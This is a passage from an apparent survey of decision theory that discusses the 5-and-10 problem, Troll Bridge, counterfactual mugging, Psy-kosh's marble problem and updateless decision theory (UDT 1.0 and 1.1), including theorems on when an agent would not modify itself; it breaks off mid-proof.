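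The assumption that the agent gives the action positive probability is harder to defend. A reader pointed out that if the probability comes only from forced exploration, the agent may have no chance to sell the bet in the rounds where it explores. It would then sell only when it takes its preferred action, and in those rounds the bet is void. Demski answers by distinguishing an agent's program from a theory of what agents should do. The theory is supposed to apply to every agent, including one that is unsure of its own action, and under this one such an agent should accept a sure loss.

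*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a similar argument against causal decision theory. In one scenario, an agent that follows the theory loses money on average by making a single choice. A second scenario extends the first to a Dutch book spread over time.

The Dutch book argument does not help an agent that is certain it will take the five. This agent expects the bookmaker's bet on the ten to be void, so the bet has no value to it, and its conditional expectation for the ten is undefined. The argument therefore does not rule out the false forecast 10 ▷ U = 0. If the agent gives the ten some positive probability, the argument requires its conditional and counterfactual expectations to agree, but it does not require either to be right. For example, the agent that takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged it has a conditional expectation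 of 0 for the ten. If its counterfactual expectation were also 0, the bookmaker could not exploit it, and it would keep taking the five.

The requirement can also favour taking both boxes. If the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent does, the agent learns nothing new about the prediction from its own choice. Its conditional expectation is then $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, and Demski accepts that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations agree will take both.

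### A safe bridge that the agent refuses to cross

If the two expectations have to agree, the simplest plan is to drop the counterfactual expectation and choose by the conditional one, as *evidential decision theory* does. The intuition behind it, which Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals, is that we work out the consequences of an action just as we would work out the consequences of learning that it happens. Demski rejects this plan because of Troll Bridge.

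Crossing safely brings 10, staying brings 0, and an exploding bridge brings −10. One can excuse an agent that acts on proofs for staying, because its bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. *Troll Bridge*, a forum post that credits the results to Eisenstat, also gives a version for an agent that weighs probabilities, and there the refusal looks like a plain mistake:

```
A():
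    if P(cross) = 0: cross
    if P(stay) = 0: stay
    otherwise: take the action with the higher conditional expectation,
        and stay if they are equal
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the line "if P(cross) = 0". If the agent's logic is consistent, it never crosses for that reason, so an agent that crossed because crossing looked good would get 10.

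Let K be the sentence "the agent crosses → U = −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that K has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. Because K has a proof, the agent gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If it gives crossing any positive probability, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10, against 0 for staying.
3. An agent with these expectations would stay. Since it crossed, P(cross) must have been 0.
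4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if K has a proof, K is true: □K → K.
6. By Löb's theorem, K has a proof.

The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it stays, without weighing any risk. Even if it thought there was a one in ten chance that it would cross for the bad reason, crossing would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. If the explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a unit, the proof would still hold and the agent would still stay, because any loss is worse than 0.

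Experience does not reliably help either. According to *Troll Bridge*, if the troll also punishes random exploration, an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross many times, getting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops.

A commenter thought the reasoning was sane when put in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. The reply drew a comparison with chess, where a player judging whether a move is insane has to work out what follows from it without assuming that whoever makes it is insane. Otherwise she may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, and it may look insane only because she always avoids it.

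All the versions depend on some form of the chicken rule, which the agent needs to keep out spurious proofs. Without it, those proofs would return, and they are the more common problem. So the post suggests that avoiding both problems may require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

### Expectations that agree in fact and differ under a supposition

A separate counterfactual blocks this proof at line 3, and it blocked the proof about PA too. Even if K has a proof, the agent may have crossed because it forecast 10, and then the troll does nothing and K is false.

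This seems to clash with the Dutch book, since the agent is holding on to a counterfactual expectation of 10 when its conditional expectation is −10. Demski resolves the conflict by noting where the difference occurs:

| | Conditional expectation for crossing | Counterfactual expectation for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 | 10 |
| Supposing that K has a proof | −10 | 10 |

The two numbers differ only under the supposition. Because they differ there, the agent would cross even if K had a proof, so the argument that gives K a proof fails. Without that proof, nothing forces the conditional expectation down to −10, so the two numbers can be equal in reality. The bookmaker has to trade with the agent as it is, so there is no difference to exploit.

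Demski calls a theory of this kind *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*. Its extra constraints should make counterfactual expectations match conditional ones as the agent gains experience, at least where feedback is good. But they must not make the two equal by definition, because that would bring back the Troll Bridge proof. The value of experiments might lead the two to match. If they keep differing for an action, a patient agent that doesn't fear a trap has reason to try the action and see which expectation is right. In Newcomb's problem, the theory would have to let the traders who forecast $1,000,000 for the closed box eventually win.

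A commenter objected that the agent needs some way to produce its counterfactual forecasts. If it uses a system of reasoning X that works much like PA, the troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the whole argument can be repeated in X. Demski agreed that this is a serious concern, since a learning agent that came to rely on such a system could again become unable to cross. The defence is to constrain counterfactuals so weakly that X lacks the rules the argument needs.

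The commenter then pointed out that, because of this weakness, an agent that begins with the forecast cross ▷ U = −10 and never crosses would also count as rational. Demski accepts this for the time being, describing the aim as "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible". So this solution permits crossing but does not require it. Like 10 ▷ U = 0, the forecast of −10 is untested, and correcting it depends on an experiment that the agent has to think worthwhile.

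Demski's 2021 post describes what a restrictive theory should achieve but doesn't construct one. In the comments, Demski sketched a possible market contract that inseparably combines a bet on an outcome with a refund if the action doesn't happen. A proof of K would then not by itself lower the price of a bet that crossing yields 10, because traders betting against it would profit only if the agent actually crossed and got −10. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". Later commenters asked whether anyone had worked out the mathematics, but the discussion contains no finished construction. Demski and colleagues have since published formal results about several versions of updateless decision theory, but these address when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

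### Committed copies and different programs

Another approach is to evaluate copies of the agent that simply take a given action, as in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, so that the forecasts don't depend on the agent's proofs about itself. This works for choosing between two bills, but other agents may treat a copy that is committed to an action differently from an agent that is still deciding.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might face an opponent that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so would change the agent's choice from defecting to cooperating. The opponent defects against a copy of the agent bound to cooperate and against a copy bound to defect, because it can't change what either copy does. The agent concludes that the opponent would exploit it if it cooperated, so it defects. The opponent also defects, as the agent predicted, and the trust rule again doesn't help. The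 opponent might have cooperated with an agent whose choice was still open.

A follow-up to the proposal deals with this by assuming that agents that read each other's code don't distinguish between a commitment and a decision still in progress. One reason for assuming this is that an agent usually can't tell whether it is being simulated or choosing for real. Another is that an opponent that refuses to cooperate with committed cooperators gives everyone a reason not to commit to cooperating. But this is an assumption about the other agents, and the agent can't make it true by reasoning more carefully about itself. Its proponent admits that it is restrictive and that a powerful predictor might violate it.

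Jessica Taylor, another researcher on these problems, has suggested two ways to do without counterfactuals about what a fixed program would return if it returned something else. Demski discusses one of them, which Taylor calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent is uncertain which action it will take, and it uses material conditionals or conditional beliefs to work out what follows from each. Demski objects that the Troll Bridge proof works with either. Taylor accepts that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches with a chicken rule, and thinks a nonrealist probably needs such a rule.

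Taylor also suggests letting the program vary. An agent that supposes it takes the five also supposes that its programmers wrote different code. The supposition is therefore consistent even if the agent proves that its actual code takes the ten, so the agent needs no chicken rule to keep out spurious proofs.

Demski objects that the supposed world may differ from the real one in too many ways. For example, an agent might have chosen between the two bills many times and always received $10 for the ten. To evaluate the five, it must imagine a program that takes the five despite that history. The most plausible world containing such a program could be very strange, and the five might be likely to pay $100 there. The agent would then take the five in the real world because of its payoff in the imagined one.

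The agent might even take the five regularly. Demski considers programs that normally take the ten, but take the five whenever they have done so at most one time in N so far. If payoffs in the worlds of such programs vary widely, and a tenth of those worlds are far better than the real one, then one of these exceptions is likely to look attractive by about N = 10. The agent would then keep taking the five about one time in ten, even though the choice should be easy to learn. Demski offers this as a rough argument, since Taylor had not specified a full decision procedure.

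Taylor replied that keeping the program fixed is even stranger, because one would have to imagine code that maximises money returning the five when the ten obviously pays more. It is easier to imagine that the agent was not a pure maximiser. Taylor granted that the theory was not yet worked out, but thought it had better prospects than one that has to reason from contradictions. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail because of the strange worlds.

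## Why the trust rule does not reach updateless cases

Most of the failing agents discussed so far relied on a bad forecast about an action they did not take. In counterfactual mugging, an agent's forecasts can all be correct, and it still does worse than an agent that pays, judged by the standard it held before it learned anything.

### A request for ten dollars after the coin has landed

In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $10.

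| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that would pay | −$10 | $100 | (−10 + 100)/2 = $45 |
| An agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An *updateful* agent values its actions after learning from what it observes. After seeing heads, it values paying at −$10 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. An *updateless* agent values its responses by its prior, the probabilities it held before the observation. It values paying at $45, so it pays.

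The problem comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the amounts are $100 and $10,000. Nesov rules out other reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it can't sign a contract in advance that would fine it for refusing. It will never meet the predictor again, so paying earns it no reputation. The coin is deterministic, so an agent that believes in many quantum worlds can't suppose that another self is collecting the money in one of them.

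An agent that chooses by counterfactual conditionals, as in the 5-and-10 problem, now has two forecasts, where U is the change in its money:

pay ▷ U = −10
refuse ▷ U = 0

Both are true, and a programmer could check them by fixing the coin at heads, replacing the call to the agent with each answer in turn, and running the program. The trust rule requires a counterfactual conclusion to be true if the agent acts on it. The agent refuses and gets 0, as forecast, so it obeys the rule. With the two bills, the trust rule and a correct forecast for the ten were enough to show that the agent takes the ten. Here, the same argument shows that the agent refuses.

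Whether the agent holds the prediction fixed when it supposes an action matters a lot in Newcomb's problem but makes no difference here. Once the coin has landed heads, the prediction affects only what the agent would have received on tails, so both ways of supposing give −10 for paying and 0 for refusing. Demski and colleagues therefore count both causal and evidential decision theory among the theories that recommend refusing.

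Experiments don't help either, because the agent already knows what each answer leads to. If the predictor came back every day, an agent that always paid would average $45 a day and could notice this, but Nesov's deal happens only once.

### Declaring the payoff on tails true as well

The value of $45 depends on the $100 that the agent would have received on tails, and neither of its two forecasts includes that money. An obvious fix is to extend the stipulation so that "if the coin had landed tails, I would have got $100" also counts as true. Demski does not discuss this extension, so the following argument is a reconstruction from Demski's axiom and the rules of the mugging.

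For this sentence, the trust rule is:

(tails ▷ U = 100) ∧ tails → U = 100

In the counterfactual mugging, the coin landed heads, so "tails" is false and the agent can't use the rule to conclude anything about U. The rule would still hold if the forecast for tails were a million instead of 100. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can test either forecast, because it can make "A = 5" or "A = 10" true by returning that number. It can't test the forecast for tails in the mugging, because its answer to the predictor doesn't change how the coin landed.

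One might object that the agent does control something about tails, since what it would have received there depends on whether it pays. We can express this by putting one conditional inside another:

pay ▷ (tails ▷ U = 100)
refuse ▷ (tails ▷ U = 0)

If the agent pays, the trust rule applies to the first of these and gives "tails ▷ U = 100", which is true. To derive "U = 100", the agent would have to apply the rule again, which requires the coin to have landed tails. It landed heads, so U, the quantity the agent cares about, is −10.

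If a designer put the prior value into the forecast, as pay ▷ U = 45, the agent would pay, and the trust rule would then imply U = 45 although the agent has lost $10. The agent's theory would be inconsistent, as it was when a designer declared that the five pays a million. The trust rule therefore excludes any forecast in which the agent gains by paying.

The trust rule does not prevent an agent from paying by mistake. An agent with the forecasts pay ▷ U = −10 and refuse ▷ U = −20 pays, loses $10 as it expected, and never tests its false forecast about refusing. It chooses the action that is best according to the prior, but only because of a spurious counterfactual.

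The argument assumes that an agent that sees heads can be sure the coin landed heads. That assumption fails if the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent and showing the copy a coin that has landed heads. The agent may then be the copy, in which case the real coin landed tails and the agent's answer decides whether the original gets $100. If the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight and cares about the original's money, paying is worth (−10 + 100)/2 = $45 even after it has looked at the coin, so an updateful agent has an ordinary reason to pay. The problem stays hard if the predictor uses some other method, such as proving theorems about the agent's code, or if a copy would not care what the original gets.

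Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* states that none of its proposals deals with problems like counterfactual mugging. Its list of open problems puts the 5-and-10 problem, Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge under "Counterfactuals" and counterfactual mugging under a separate heading, "Logical Updatelessness". Demski has many reservations about logical updatelessness but still considers it the best hope for the problems in that group.

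### An agent with accurate forecasts that still refuses

The trust rule left the forecast for the ten open. A better theory of counterfactuals might settle that forecast and still not lead the agent to pay, since one agent with proven guarantees about both its forecasts and its payoff refuses to pay.

This agent's world has a hidden state. The agent makes an observation and reports an expected payoff for each action, and the world carries out the action with the highest reported payoff. With a small probability ε, the world instead carries out a random action. The agent starts with a correct probability distribution over all of this, including its own behaviour.

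The observation shows the agent whether an override is coming. If none is, the agent can work out which action it will take, and every other action has probability zero. To get an expected payoff for such an action anyway, the agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It uses the observation to work out how likely each hidden state is.
2. It keeps these probabilities and forgets the observation.
3. It supposes that the action happens and calculates the average payoff.

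Once the agent forgets the observation, it no longer knows that there is no override. An override is equally likely in every state, so every action again has a positive probability. For the first step, the agent needs to know how its observations encode the hidden states, but nobody has told it. It therefore considers the possible codes and uses the one with the highest expected payoff under its prior.

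The accuracy theorem concerns the forecast for the action the agent takes. If there is no override and payoffs are at most M in size, then with probability at least 1 − √ε, this forecast is within 4M√ε of the action's true expected payoff in the actual state. If ε is 1/10,000, the error is at most 4% of M with probability at least 99%. This is close to a statistical version of the trust rule.

The optimality theorem gives the agent's average payoff as:

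ε × (average payoff of a random action)
+ (1 − ε) × (payoff of the best action in each state, averaged over the states)

No agent can do better in this setting, because it can't control the overrides. With the two bills and ε at 1%, the formula gives 0.01 × 7.50 + 0.99 × 10 = $9.975, so the agent takes the ten whenever it isn't overridden.

The agent's designer nevertheless counts it as a flaw that the agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes that the payoff depends only on the hidden state and the action. In the mugging, the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. If each state is considered separately, the best action after heads is to refuse.

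The designer adds that the agent has only one of two types of updatelessness, which LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging calls all-upside and mixed-upside. In an all-upside case, the agent is better off for sticking to its earlier plan. In a mixed-upside case such as the mugging, it accepts a loss so that it would have gained if things had gone differently.

A similar limit came up in the discussion of *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong proposal for agents that act on proofs about themselves. A commenter agreed that the proposal works for the two bills, but thought its counterfactual was basically the *do* operator, the standard way to cut an event off from its causes in a causal model. The commenter therefore doubted that it would work for other problems that proof-based updateless agents were meant to solve. The proposer replied that the 5-and-10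 problem was perhaps the easiest decision imaginable, and that the proposal was only meant to make such decisions solvable at all. The same doubt applies to substitution, which fixes the agent's action in the situation the agent has already observed.

### When taking the five is the better plan

Garrabrant's second obstacle, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, combines the 5-and-10 problem with counterfactual mugging. Before choosing between the five and the ten, the agent observes a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor does not know b but can work out what the agent would do for either value. The agent always keeps the bill it takes. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the five if b had been 0.

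With a reward of $100, the agent's four possible plans come out as follows:

| When b = 0 | When b = 1 | Payoff when b = 0 | Payoff when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the five | takes the ten | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| takes the five | takes the five | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| takes the ten | takes the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| takes the ten | takes the five | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

If the agent sees that b is 0, no reward is on offer, the five pays $5 and the ten pays $10. This is the 5-and-10 problem, and an agent with correct counterfactuals takes the ten. If it sees that b is 1, it again takes the ten, because it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. It averages $10, while an agent that took the five when b is 0 would average $57.50. A repair that makes an agent take the ten in the original problem therefore makes it earn less on average here.

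Garrabrant designed this case to avoid the first obstacle, where the predictor could not tell when the agent was exploring. The new predictor is powerful enough to foresee each exploration. But if the agent experiments by taking the five when b is 0, it gets only $5, because the reward comes only when b is 1, so it never learns from its trials what taking the five is worth.

Garrabrant thinks this kind of thing happens all the time, though the set-up looks contrived. Someone who sometimes has a secret may do well to be evasive even when she has none, so that being evasive doesn't reveal when she has one. She accepts the social harm on days without a secret in order to protect her secret on days when she has one. Poker players face the same problem with weak and strong hands.

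The wiki entry describes a card game of Garrabrant's that makes this precise. A player draws a high or low card and may show it to an opponent, who can predict her habits almost perfectly but does not watch her after she has drawn. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing, so showing it looks like the best move. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, the opponent can only state a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Garrabrant prefers this game to the mugging, which feels like somebody's trick, because here the player creates the problem herself by wanting to keep information back.

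### Twenty people with marbles

Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem, named after the LessWrong contributor who proposed it, needs no predictor. Twenty people who all care about the group's total can discuss their plan in advance. A fair coin then decides which of two buckets of marbles the organiser uses. One has 18 green and 2 red, and the other has 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble and looks at it without seeing the others'. The organiser asks each person with a green marble whether to give $1 to everyone with a green marble and take $3 from everyone with a red one, and does so if all those asked agree.

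With the mostly green bucket, the group gains 18 × 1 − 2 × 3 = $12. With the mostly red one, it loses 18 × 3 − 2 × 1 = $52. Before the draw, agreeing has an expected value of (12 − 52)/2 = −$20, so the group should plan to say no. But someone who draws a green marble assigns 90% probability to the mostly green bucket. Agreeing now seems to have an expected value of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60, so she says yes.

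Her forecast is accurate. In twenty games, ten with each bucket, people draw 200 green marbles, and the group's result averaged over those draws is $5.60. But the group loses an average of $20 per game. The two averages differ because a game with the mostly green bucket has nine times as many people making the forecast, so it counts nine times as much in the average over draws. Checking forecasts against results, as the trust rule recommends, would therefore not reveal a mistake.

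*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the puzzle with ten people who want to help a charity. The organiser tosses a coin and makes one of them a "decider" if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. If all the deciders say yes, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 in either case, and if they disagree, it gets nothing. Before the toss, the expected donation is $550 for yes and $700 for no. A person who learns that she is a decider assigns tails a probability of 90%, which raises the expected donation for yes to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. The problem is to explain what is wrong with the second calculation, and updateless decision theory does not count as an answer.

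Some commenters replied that a decider in a group of nine is responsible for only a ninth of the outcome. Her share is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 if she says yes and 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140 if she says no, so saying no is again better. This gives the right answer, but she needs a rule for dividing responsibility as well as a correct forecast.

Another commenter imagined an outsider who opens one of the ten doors and then answers for everybody. If she picks the door at random and finds a decider, the 90% and $910 figures are correct for her. By saying yes when she finds a decider and no when she doesn't, she earns the charity (910 + 700)/2 = $805 on average, more than always saying no would earn. The deciders can't do the same, because somebody learns that she is a decider however the coin lands. If all deciders act on this news, they say yes in every game and the charity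 gets $550 on average.

One commenter questioned whether there was an error to find, and compared the post's question to asking for the error in refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. In that case, the commenter thought, people can apply a decision theory correctly and the theory itself fails.

The two problems are in fact closely related. Suppose the twenty people share a bank account and face the mugging's amounts. If everyone with a green marble agrees, the account pays $10 on heads and receives $100 on tails. The organiser can vary the number of green marbles:

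| Green marbles on heads | Green marbles on tails | Value of agreeing before the draw | Value of agreeing to someone with a green marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | $45 | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100 = $1 |
| 19 | 1 | $45 | 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 100 = −$4.50 |
| 20 | 0 | $45 | −$10 |

With 18 green marbles on heads, an updateful person still agrees to the plan. With 19 she refuses, although the plan's value has not changed. With 20, the case becomes counterfactual mugging. Nobody draws a green marble on tails, so the organiser has no one to ask and has to predict what people with green marbles would have said.

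The mugging is therefore the limit of a series of problems without a predictor, so we can't blame its difficulty on the predictor alone. It also follows that an unreachable condition is only the extreme case. In the first two rows, someone with a green marble knows that the coin may have landed tails, and an updateful person gives that possibility too little weight compared with the plan made in advance.

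### The case for refusing

All these calculations measure an agent by its prior. Someone who refuses to pay can accept the calculations but deny that the prior is the right standard. If she had heard of the deal yesterday, she would gladly have signed a contract to pay, because she might then have received $100, but today she knows that she won't. Similarly, a person can reasonably pay $5 for a lottery ticket and no longer value it at $5 after the draw. On this view, agreeing to pay yesterday and handing over the money today are separate decisions, and each should use the information available when she makes it.

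A commenter on Nesov's post gave the usual reply, that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. But the refuser says only that being that sort of person would have been useful before the coin landed, which does not imply that paying is useful now.

Another reader tried to make paying seem natural with an everyday example. Your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a lottery ticket for you while you are out. It is one of the last two tickets, and one of the two will win $10,000. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most of us would probably feel we owe it to him. Other readers pointed out that you have a long relationship with Bob and want him to do such favours again, neither of which is true of the predictor. These differences could explain why we would pay Bob, so the example gives little support to paying the predictor.

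The intuition for paying also weakens when the predictor demands a greater sacrifice. One commenter imagined a predictor who might have explained how to build a safe superintelligence, but now asks you to murder fifteen people. If the missed benefit is large enough, an updateless agent would commit the murders. One reader accepted this, and another answered that anyone who seems to receive such an offer has more likely gone insane. The second reader gave a reason to disbelieve the predictor, but didn't say what to do if the offer is real. Someone who would refuse even then thinks that harm to actual people counts for more than a benefit nobody will ever receive, and she can give the same reason for keeping her $10.

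Selfishness provides another reason. A commenter on *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, was unsure whether updateless decision theory is right about the mugging, because it seems incompatible with selfishness. If someone copies an updateless agent, both copies care equally about what happens to the first one, whereas a selfish person cares about herself. In the discussion of Psy-kosh's problem, a commenter recast the mugging with two people who don't care about each other. A coin decides which of them must choose whether to give up $100. If that person agrees, the other gets $10,000. Once the coin has landed, a selfish person refuses, and few would call this an error in reasoning. Someone who refuses in the original mugging can say that the self who would have seen tails is like that other person to her.

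It is also unclear which prior an updateless agent should use. A second predictor might give $100 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay the first one. Let p be the prior probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. An agent that would pay expects 45 × (1 − p) dollars, and one that would refuse expects 100 × p, so refusing is better when p is above 9/29, or about 31%. An updateful agent that has met the first predictor can ignore the second. But if an updateless agent must ignore what it has learned about the coin, it seems it must also ignore which predictor it has met. Defenders of paying answer that nobody has reason to think the second predictor is that likely. They may be right, but the agent's choice then depends on a probability it assigned before it knew anything about its situation, while the refuser needs to know only the rules of the deal and the result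 of the toss.

The trust rule works normally in a symmetric version of the mugging, where the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands and then gives the agent $100 if it would also have paid on the other result. An agent that pays gets $90 for certain, and one that refuses gets nothing. An updateful agent that knows it would answer the same way on either result can infer the prediction from its own answer. It then forecasts pay ▷ U = 90 and refuse ▷ U = 0, and it pays. The symmetric version therefore doesn't show that refusing is wrong when the predictor asks on heads only.

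Garrabrant's two-bill problem is a harder case for the refuser. Before she sees b, she knows that she will take the ten either way and average $10. She would prefer to bind herself to take the five when b is 0, or to replace her decision theory with one that would have her take it. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, even if the case arises only in theory. The refuser can reply that sensible people sometimes bind themselves in advance, but she has to accept that, by her own theory, she should replace that theory whenever she expects such a problem.

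A programmer who designs an agent before the toss has a simpler choice. Slepnev's test compares agents by what the same world program returns for them. If the mugging's program includes the toss, it returns an average of $45 for an agent that pays and nothing for one that refuses. If the program starts after the coin has landed heads, the agent that refuses ends up with $10 more. The trust rule does not determine which program to use.

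## What an updateless agent has to trust instead

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging needs a rule that ranks its actions by the prior. Wei Dai proposed one in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Demski and colleagues write this rule, *UDT 1.0*, as:

```
π*(o) = argmax over actions a of  E(u | π*(o) = a)
```

Here o is the agent's observation, π* is its own policy, and u is its payoff. "Argmax" picks the action that makes the expression after it largest, and E is the average under the prior. The agent uses its observation only to know which choice it faces. After the agent sees heads, "I pay when I see heads" still has its prior value of $45, so the agent pays.

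The rule values actions by conditional expectations. An agent that is already certain how it responds to o gives its other responses probability zero, so their values are again undefined. Dai's agent was to estimate the results of each possible output by "mathematical intuition", but McAllister (2011) notes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that Dai does not explain precisely how this intuition works. An updateless agent choosing between the two bills therefore still needs a good forecast of what would happen if it took the ten.

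### Two presses of a button

Dai soon noticed a separate flaw, which Demski and colleagues illustrate with a game. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout.

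Suppose the agent's prior assigns a 20% probability to pressing green on the other occasion, whatever it presses on this one. Pressing green then has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2, and pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, so the agent presses red both times and ends up with $5. It would press green only if that probability were above one third.

The agent can go wrong here without a spurious counterfactual. If it is certain that it presses red on the other occasion, it forecasts $5 for red and $0 for green, and both forecasts are correct. Replacing one press at a time in the world's program gives the same amounts. Only changing both presses together reveals the mistake. If the experimenter did not say which occasion it was, the agent would observe the same thing both times, so "I press green when I see this" would apply to both presses and UDT 1.0 would press green.

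Dai's correction, *UDT 1.1*, chooses the whole policy at once:

```
π* = argmax over policies π of  E(u | π* = π)
```

The button game has four policies. Pressing green twice yields $10, pressing red twice yields $5, and the two mixed policies yield nothing. The agent therefore presses green both times, and what it expected itself to do beforehand no longer matters.

One LessWrong reader defended UDT 1.0 on a similar puzzle, arguing that the agent coordinates with itself if its mathematical intuition already predicts the right choice on the other occasion. Another reader called this cheating, because the designer has put the solution into the intuition. UDT 1.1 doesn't need this help, but it has to compare complete policies. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, there are more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues think nobody can build a powerful agent this way,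 because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation.

### Relying on choices the agent will never make

A UDT 1.0 agent presses green only if it trusts itself to press green on the other occasion. In the button game it will make both choices, but in other cases it relies on a choice that it never makes.

In the symmetric mugging, the predictor asks for money whether the coin lands heads or tails, and rewards only an agent that would pay on both results. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and let q be the prior probability that the agent would pay after tails. An agent that pays on both results gains $90, while one that pays on only one result loses $10 half the time, or $5 on average. So the agent values paying at 90q − 5(1 − q) and refusing at −5q, and it pays if q is above 5%.

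The trust rule doesn't help determine q, because it concerns only the action the agent takes. The agent has to judge, from what it knows about its own program, whether it would respond well to tails according to the same prior it uses now. If it used updated probabilities after tails and the prior after heads, it could not count on its two responses to fit together.

### Why the agent would leave its own program alone

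Demski and colleagues treat trust as the absence of a wish to modify, so they give the agent some self-modifying actions, such as rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron. Each of these actions forces a particular response to some other observation. Each also has a lookalike, in which the agent only pretends to use the iron. A policy's *effective* version replaces every self-modifying action with its lookalike and writes in the responses that the action would have forced. The two versions look the same from outside, but in the effective one the agent never changes its program.

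*Policy fairness* is the assumption that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected payoff. In a fair world, an agent may get a lower payoff for walking east, since it could have walked elsewhere, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python.

Given policy fairness, an agent that uses UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, because every such policy has an effective version that involves no self-modification and is worth exactly as much. For example, pressing green is worth as much to the agent as rewiring itself to press green.

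A reader gave Demski a reason to doubt the fairness assumption. An earlier act that forces a later decision may be correlated with different things than the decision itself. For example, a person who programs a machine to take some action probably decides as other people would, while a machine that makes the same decision a thousand years later may decide as other machines would. If the payoff depends on what those others do, the two ways of reaching the same action differ in value. Demski replied that such proofs always need assumptions, and that this one seemed in the spirit of updateless decision theory. But the reader would not want to rely on it in practice.

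Another reason Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem is that UDT 1.1 fixes every response in a single calculation, so the agent has no separate later decision to trust. They want a result that respects the *Vingean principle*, from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. This principle requires a proof of trust to allow that the agent can't predict what it will later do.

UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, but it needs a second assumption, *policy coordination*, which says that if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each single response in π must look at least as good as the actual response. The agent with the 20% prior violates this, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but pressing green on one occasion looks worse than pressing red. If the agent could rewire its second press while making the first,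 it would value "press green now and force green later" at $10 and pressing red at $4, so it would rewire itself.

If fairness and coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation, so that its actual policy contained that action. By fairness, the effective version of that policy is worth just as much. By coordination, the effective version's response at that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response modifies nothing, so the preference could not have been strict.

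Demski and colleagues find policy coordination too strong because it assumes nearly everything they wanted to explain. They assume that the agent regards its other choices as good, a premise they call "bold and unjustifiable", and the agent trusts those choices only because of this assumption. The proof doesn't involve the agent examining how it makes decisions.

### Knowing how good a choice is before knowing what it is

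In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0, but it need not know which actions this produces. The theorem requires an assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*.

With two observations, the agent compares pairs of responses, one for each observation. It can describe its response to the second observation by naming the action ("I press green") or by saying how the action is chosen ("I press whichever button belongs to the best pair"). Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect at least as much from the second description as from the best pair it could name.

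In the button game, the best pair is green and green, worth $10. Suppose that comparing the four pairs took a long calculation, and that the agent gave only an 80% probability to green being the second half of the best pair. If it presses green now and later presses whichever button the calculation favours, it expects 0.8 × 10 = $8. Pressing red now would be worth 0.2 × 5 = $1. The description is therefore worth $8, $2 less than the pair it describes, so the assumption fails. The agent has a reason to modify itself, because forcing green on the second press is worth $10.

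The remaining assumptions do smaller jobs. A self-modifying action may change only one response, and only at a different observation. *Fine-grained fairness* makes that action worth as much as its lookalike combined with the forced response. *Action coordination* requires the agent to be certain that the response which looks best alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair. The proof then runs:

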